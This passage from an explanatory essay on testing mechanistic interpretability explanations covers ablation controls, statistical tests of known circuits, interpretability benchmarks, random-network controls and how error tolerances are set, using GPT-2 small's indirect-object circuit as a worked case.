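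Holding later parts of the network fixed reverses a result in the indirect-object circuit. Without this precaution, the name movers scored 0.14 and their backups 0.74, so the backups looked far more important. With it, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Researchers seldom know which parts to hold fixed, so the method averages over many random choices.

A circuit can also seem important because it contains parts that the network needs for everything. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore calculate

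net = min(1, damage to this task) − average damage to other tasks.

If removing a circuit destroys the behaviour completely and does a quarter as much damage to other tasks, its net score is 0.75. A low score casts doubt on the circuit but does not refute it, because a part used in many tasks can still contribute to this one.

Step 5 can settle some cases that scores for whole circuits can't. In the network whose output is 1 whenever A or C is 1, a circuit with only A and one with only C are equally faithful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that we can't choose between them by preferring small circuits, because exchanging A and C leaves the network unchanged. But if we force A to 1 when x is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas the circuit with only C predicts 0. The same test on C rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit with both. We know which interventions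 to try here, but finding them is the main difficulty in a large network.

### Statistical tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria into three strict tests:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the whole model should each do better than the other about equally often. If Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's on an input, the probability that Δ is positive must be within 0.1 of one half.
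- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the model's original performance. If the two still vary together, the rest of the network has kept information about the task.
- *Minimality*: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one that the researchers added at random.

The tests covered six circuits. Two came from Tracr, software that compiles a program into a transformer, so their mechanisms were known. Researchers had found the other four by studying trained models. Among these, the induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a description of a Python function, and the greater-than circuit completes a range of years.

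| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The circuits with known mechanisms pass, which is reassuring, but a circuit can fail one of these tests without being mistaken. This is particularly clear for the equivalence test, which checks whether errors are balanced, while an idealisation needs them to be small. If we take y as the score, explanation 1 passes in the toy network because ignoring B makes the prediction too high on half of the runs and too low on the other half. It would still pass if B added or subtracted 5 instead of 0.1, but a circuit that always scored 0.001 below the model would fail.

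Passing the equivalence and independence tests is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit passes whenever the data don't show a problem. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often these tests miss a problem.

Their more flexible tests compare a circuit with random ones. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits 90 per cent the size of the whole model, so chance does not explain their scores. However, about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, could be removed without much loss of faithfulness.

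Removing a circuit was a less dependable test. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with ones from altered prompts, removing either of these two circuits did more harm than removing the whole model. This didn't happen with zero ablation, which sets activations to zero. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit can't alone establish the circuit's quality.

### Networks whose mechanism is known

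Compiled networks are rather unlike trained ones. As a compromise, *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers trained so that chosen components carry out a known algorithm. Researchers can compare a proposed circuit with the true one. *InterpBench* presents this as a minimum test, since a method that fails here is unlikely to succeed on a leading language model.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) counted the errors that three automated methods made on 16 of these networks. Between 72 and 81 per cent were missed connections, and the rest were connections wrongly included. The two more accurate methods made a little over two errors per network. If this pattern holds elsewhere, automated circuits are more often incomplete than mistaken about which connections matter, although the counts don't test any claim about what the parts compute.

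The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) combines a network of this kind with ordinary language models, for which nobody knows the true circuit. For the language models, it measures how far circuits of different sizes are from the whole model's behaviour. If f(k) is the share of the model's logit difference that a circuit with a proportion k of the connections recovers, the distance is

CMD = average of |1 − f(k)| over all sizes k.

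In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report private test set scores for methods including edge attribution patching (EAP) and a refinement, EAP-IG. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, and EAP-IG combines estimates from several points between two inputs.

| Method | Recovery of the known circuit (higher is better) | Distance on the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
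|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| EAP with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP with activations from altered prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, varying the input | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

The last three methods are tied on GPT-2 small but differ in how well they recover a known circuit. EAP with average activations recovers it better than two of them, even though its distance on GPT-2 small is nearly ten times as large. These results give no reason to think that a good behavioural score is a good guide to the mechanism, though they don't prove that it is a poor one, because the two columns concern different networks.

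Later entries to the competition reduced the distance on GPT-2 small to 0.02, but they don't include a score for the known circuit. One of these entries, which scores whole paths through the network, got 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5, where random choice got 0.72. The hardest case was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answering difficult school science questions, where the best distance was 0.18.

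Methods have improved since the benchmark appeared. Compared with the benchmark's original results, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the best distance on three of five tasks with Llama 3.1 and the second-best on the other two. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that a single untuned run of their method achieved a better distance than the published circuits of another recent method.

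They also point out that the measure gives every circuit size equal weight, even though almost any method does well once a circuit contains half of the network. Suppose a method recovers nothing until its circuits contain 2 per cent of the connections, and recovers everything above that size. Its distance is only 0.02, even though it finds none of the small circuits that a person might understand.

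A score can also rank a worse circuit above a better one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, took known or published circuits and swapped some of their parts for an equal number of others. They then checked whether KL divergence gave the better score to the circuit that matched the model's answers more often on new prompts. In one network with a known mechanism, zero ablation led to the wrong choice in 71.7 per cent of comparisons between the true circuit and an altered one. The wrongly chosen circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average. Using activations from other prompts instead of zeros reduced the wrong choices to 1.1 per cent.

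That contrast makes using other prompts look somewhat better than it is, because Geng and colleagues also used other prompts to decide which circuit was better. Even so, this method led to the wrong choice in 13 to 24 per cent of comparisons between circuits that automated methods had found in language models. The researchers attribute these errors to the replaced activations, which give the circuit's own parts inputs they would not normally receive. Restoring some of the normal inputs corrected 96 of 100 persistent errors the researchers selected for this test.

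Another check is whether a circuit contains the parts that people have already found. *MechRL* (2026), which trains an AI agent to search for circuits, uses this check, a removal test and a comparison with random circuits. It takes agreement with published circuits to show that its own circuit captures the real mechanism. The agreement is useful evidence, but published circuits can also be wrong, so networks with known mechanisms are more valuable for this check.

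### Controls with random networks

Researchers have found plausible explanations even in networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and asking how often the same method does as well on random networks. The answer is a p-value:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks).

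If 3 out of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none match the trained network, twenty random networks are enough to bring p below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this test to simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations. For the tone of film reviews, classifiers on every layer of trained BERT did better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from classifiers on 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only classifiers on the middle layers passed the test. Much of the information is already in the words and remains after passing through random layers.

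This control can show that a result isn't specific to the trained network. Interventions are still needed to show that the network uses the information, because even a classifier that does better on the trained network than on every random one detects only what the activations contain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends randomising only some of a network's layers as a control, and reporting every explanation that fits equally well instead of choosing one.

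Researchers who try many circuits and adjust their hypotheses along the way need another precaution, because the best score among many is partly due to luck. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes tests whose error rates remain valid even if researchers check the results repeatedly and choose when to stop as they go. A simpler safeguard is to test the final account on new data.

### Four verdicts

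The procedure can end in one of four ways.

| Verdict | Pattern of results | Example from the toy network |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | A part that the account calls operative has no effect on the contrast, even with possible backups removed or held fixed, or swaps contradict the function it gives to a part | Explanation 2, because changing C never changes y |
| Incomplete | The claimed parts and functions pass, but something the account leaves out changes the contrast by more than the tolerance | Explanation 1, if the question is why y is 2.1 and not 1.9 |
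| Idealised but adequate | The claimed parts and functions pass, and all the simplifications together stay within the tolerance, on new inputs as well as old | Explanation 1, if the question is why y is near 2 and not near 0 |
| Undetermined | An incompatible rival or a control passes the same tests, or the result changes with equally reasonable settings | Explanations 1 and 2, if the only evidence is ordinary runs |

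Whether an explanation is incomplete or mistaken depends partly on what the researcher wrote down in step 2. Explanation 1 is an incomplete answer to why y is 2.1 and not 1.9 if it doesn't mention B, and a mistaken one if it says that B has no effect. Similarly, a circuit that omits a backup is incomplete, but the claim that the circuit is the only route to the output is mistaken.

"Undetermined" is probably the right verdict more often than published work suggests. *Explanation Multiplicity* ran automated searches for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small with thousands of combinations of settings taken from published software. Of the circuits that met its criteria, 48 per cent were mainly in the early layers and 44 per cent mainly in the late layers. Much of this variation came from differences in circuit size. But even among circuits of the same size, two chosen at random differed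 27 per cent of the time in whether the early, middle or late layers dominated, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits. A researcher who ran only one of these searches would have some evidence about where the behaviour is, but not enough to be confident. The result covers one model and one task, and doesn't cover circuits that people have worked out by hand and tested part by part.

### The verdicts applied to the indirect-object circuit

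The hand-found circuit makes a claim about which heads matter and another about what they compute, and the evidence for the two is different.

The claim about heads can be judged as an explanation of GPT-2 small's average preference for "Mary" over "John" in sentences of the original kind. The name movers have a large effect once later parts of the model can't compensate, and random circuits do much worse than this one. The circuit keeps 87 per cent of the preference, so the list of heads is idealised but adequate if a shortfall of 13 per cent is acceptable. The evidence for the individual connections is weaker, because about a fifth of them seem to contribute little and it hasn't been determined whether those do anything in the full model.

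The list of heads is incomplete for more demanding questions. In the sentence where Steven gives a kiss to someone, the circuit outputs "Steven" with high confidence while the full model outputs "Alicia", so something outside the circuit affects the model's output. The list also doesn't fully explain why the model produces a name at all rather than "them".

According to the three-step account of what the heads compute, the model discards any name that occurs twice. Swaps support part of this account by showing that the early heads pass on where the repeated name first occurred. "Discard" is a reasonable idealisation for the original sentences, because only "John" is repeated in them and it makes no difference whether the model discards the name completely or only makes it less likely.

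When a sentence repeats both names, a model that completely discarded repeated names would have no name left, yet GPT-2 small usually prefers the right one. The three-step claim is therefore a mistaken account of those sentences, even though the heads are the same. Reporting only that the circuit "generalises" would hide that mistake.

### Who chooses the tolerance

One objection to this procedure is that any account will pass if the tolerance is loose enough. The verdict on the heads depended on accepting a shortfall of 13 per cent, and someone who chooses a tolerance of 15 per cent after seeing that score has just decided that the circuit should pass.

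With a tolerance of 2.1, explanation 2's predictions would pass, because it is wrong by at most 2.1 when x is 1 and we force A to 0. But the claim that y is always 1 would also pass, since it is never wrong by more than 1.1, and it names no mechanism. A tolerance is too loose to test a mechanism if a claim that names no mechanism can meet it.

A loose tolerance also can't justify attributing an effect to a part that has none. The tolerance limits how much an account may leave out or get slightly wrong, but explanation 2 includes an effect of C that does not appear in step 3.

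This still leaves a range of tolerances for accounts like explanation 1, and the use of the explanation should determine which one applies. Someone who only needs to know whether y is above or below 1 can accept any error smaller than 1. Even an error of 0.1 is too large if they need to know the sign of y when x is 0.

*Explanation Multiplicity* is a good example of setting the standard first. It asks whether a circuit could serve as evidence in the technical documents that European law requires for high-risk AI systems. For that use, two competent analysts should reach the same conclusion. Before the main experiment, the author therefore set three thresholds for agreement and drafted a summary for either outcome. The loosest threshold required at least 80 per cent of the circuits to support the same statement. Only 41 per cent supported the most common statement, so the evidence failed at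 every threshold.

Not every use has such a clear number, and researchers exploring a network may not yet know what their explanation is for. They can report the size of the errors without deciding whether the explanation is mistaken or idealised. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that its framework can't stop researchers from choosing a task that favours their preferred explanation, and asks only that they report the choice. Readers can then see whether the standard was convenient, but it is better to record the standard, with a date, before running the tests, because this also shows that nobody changed it to fit the result.
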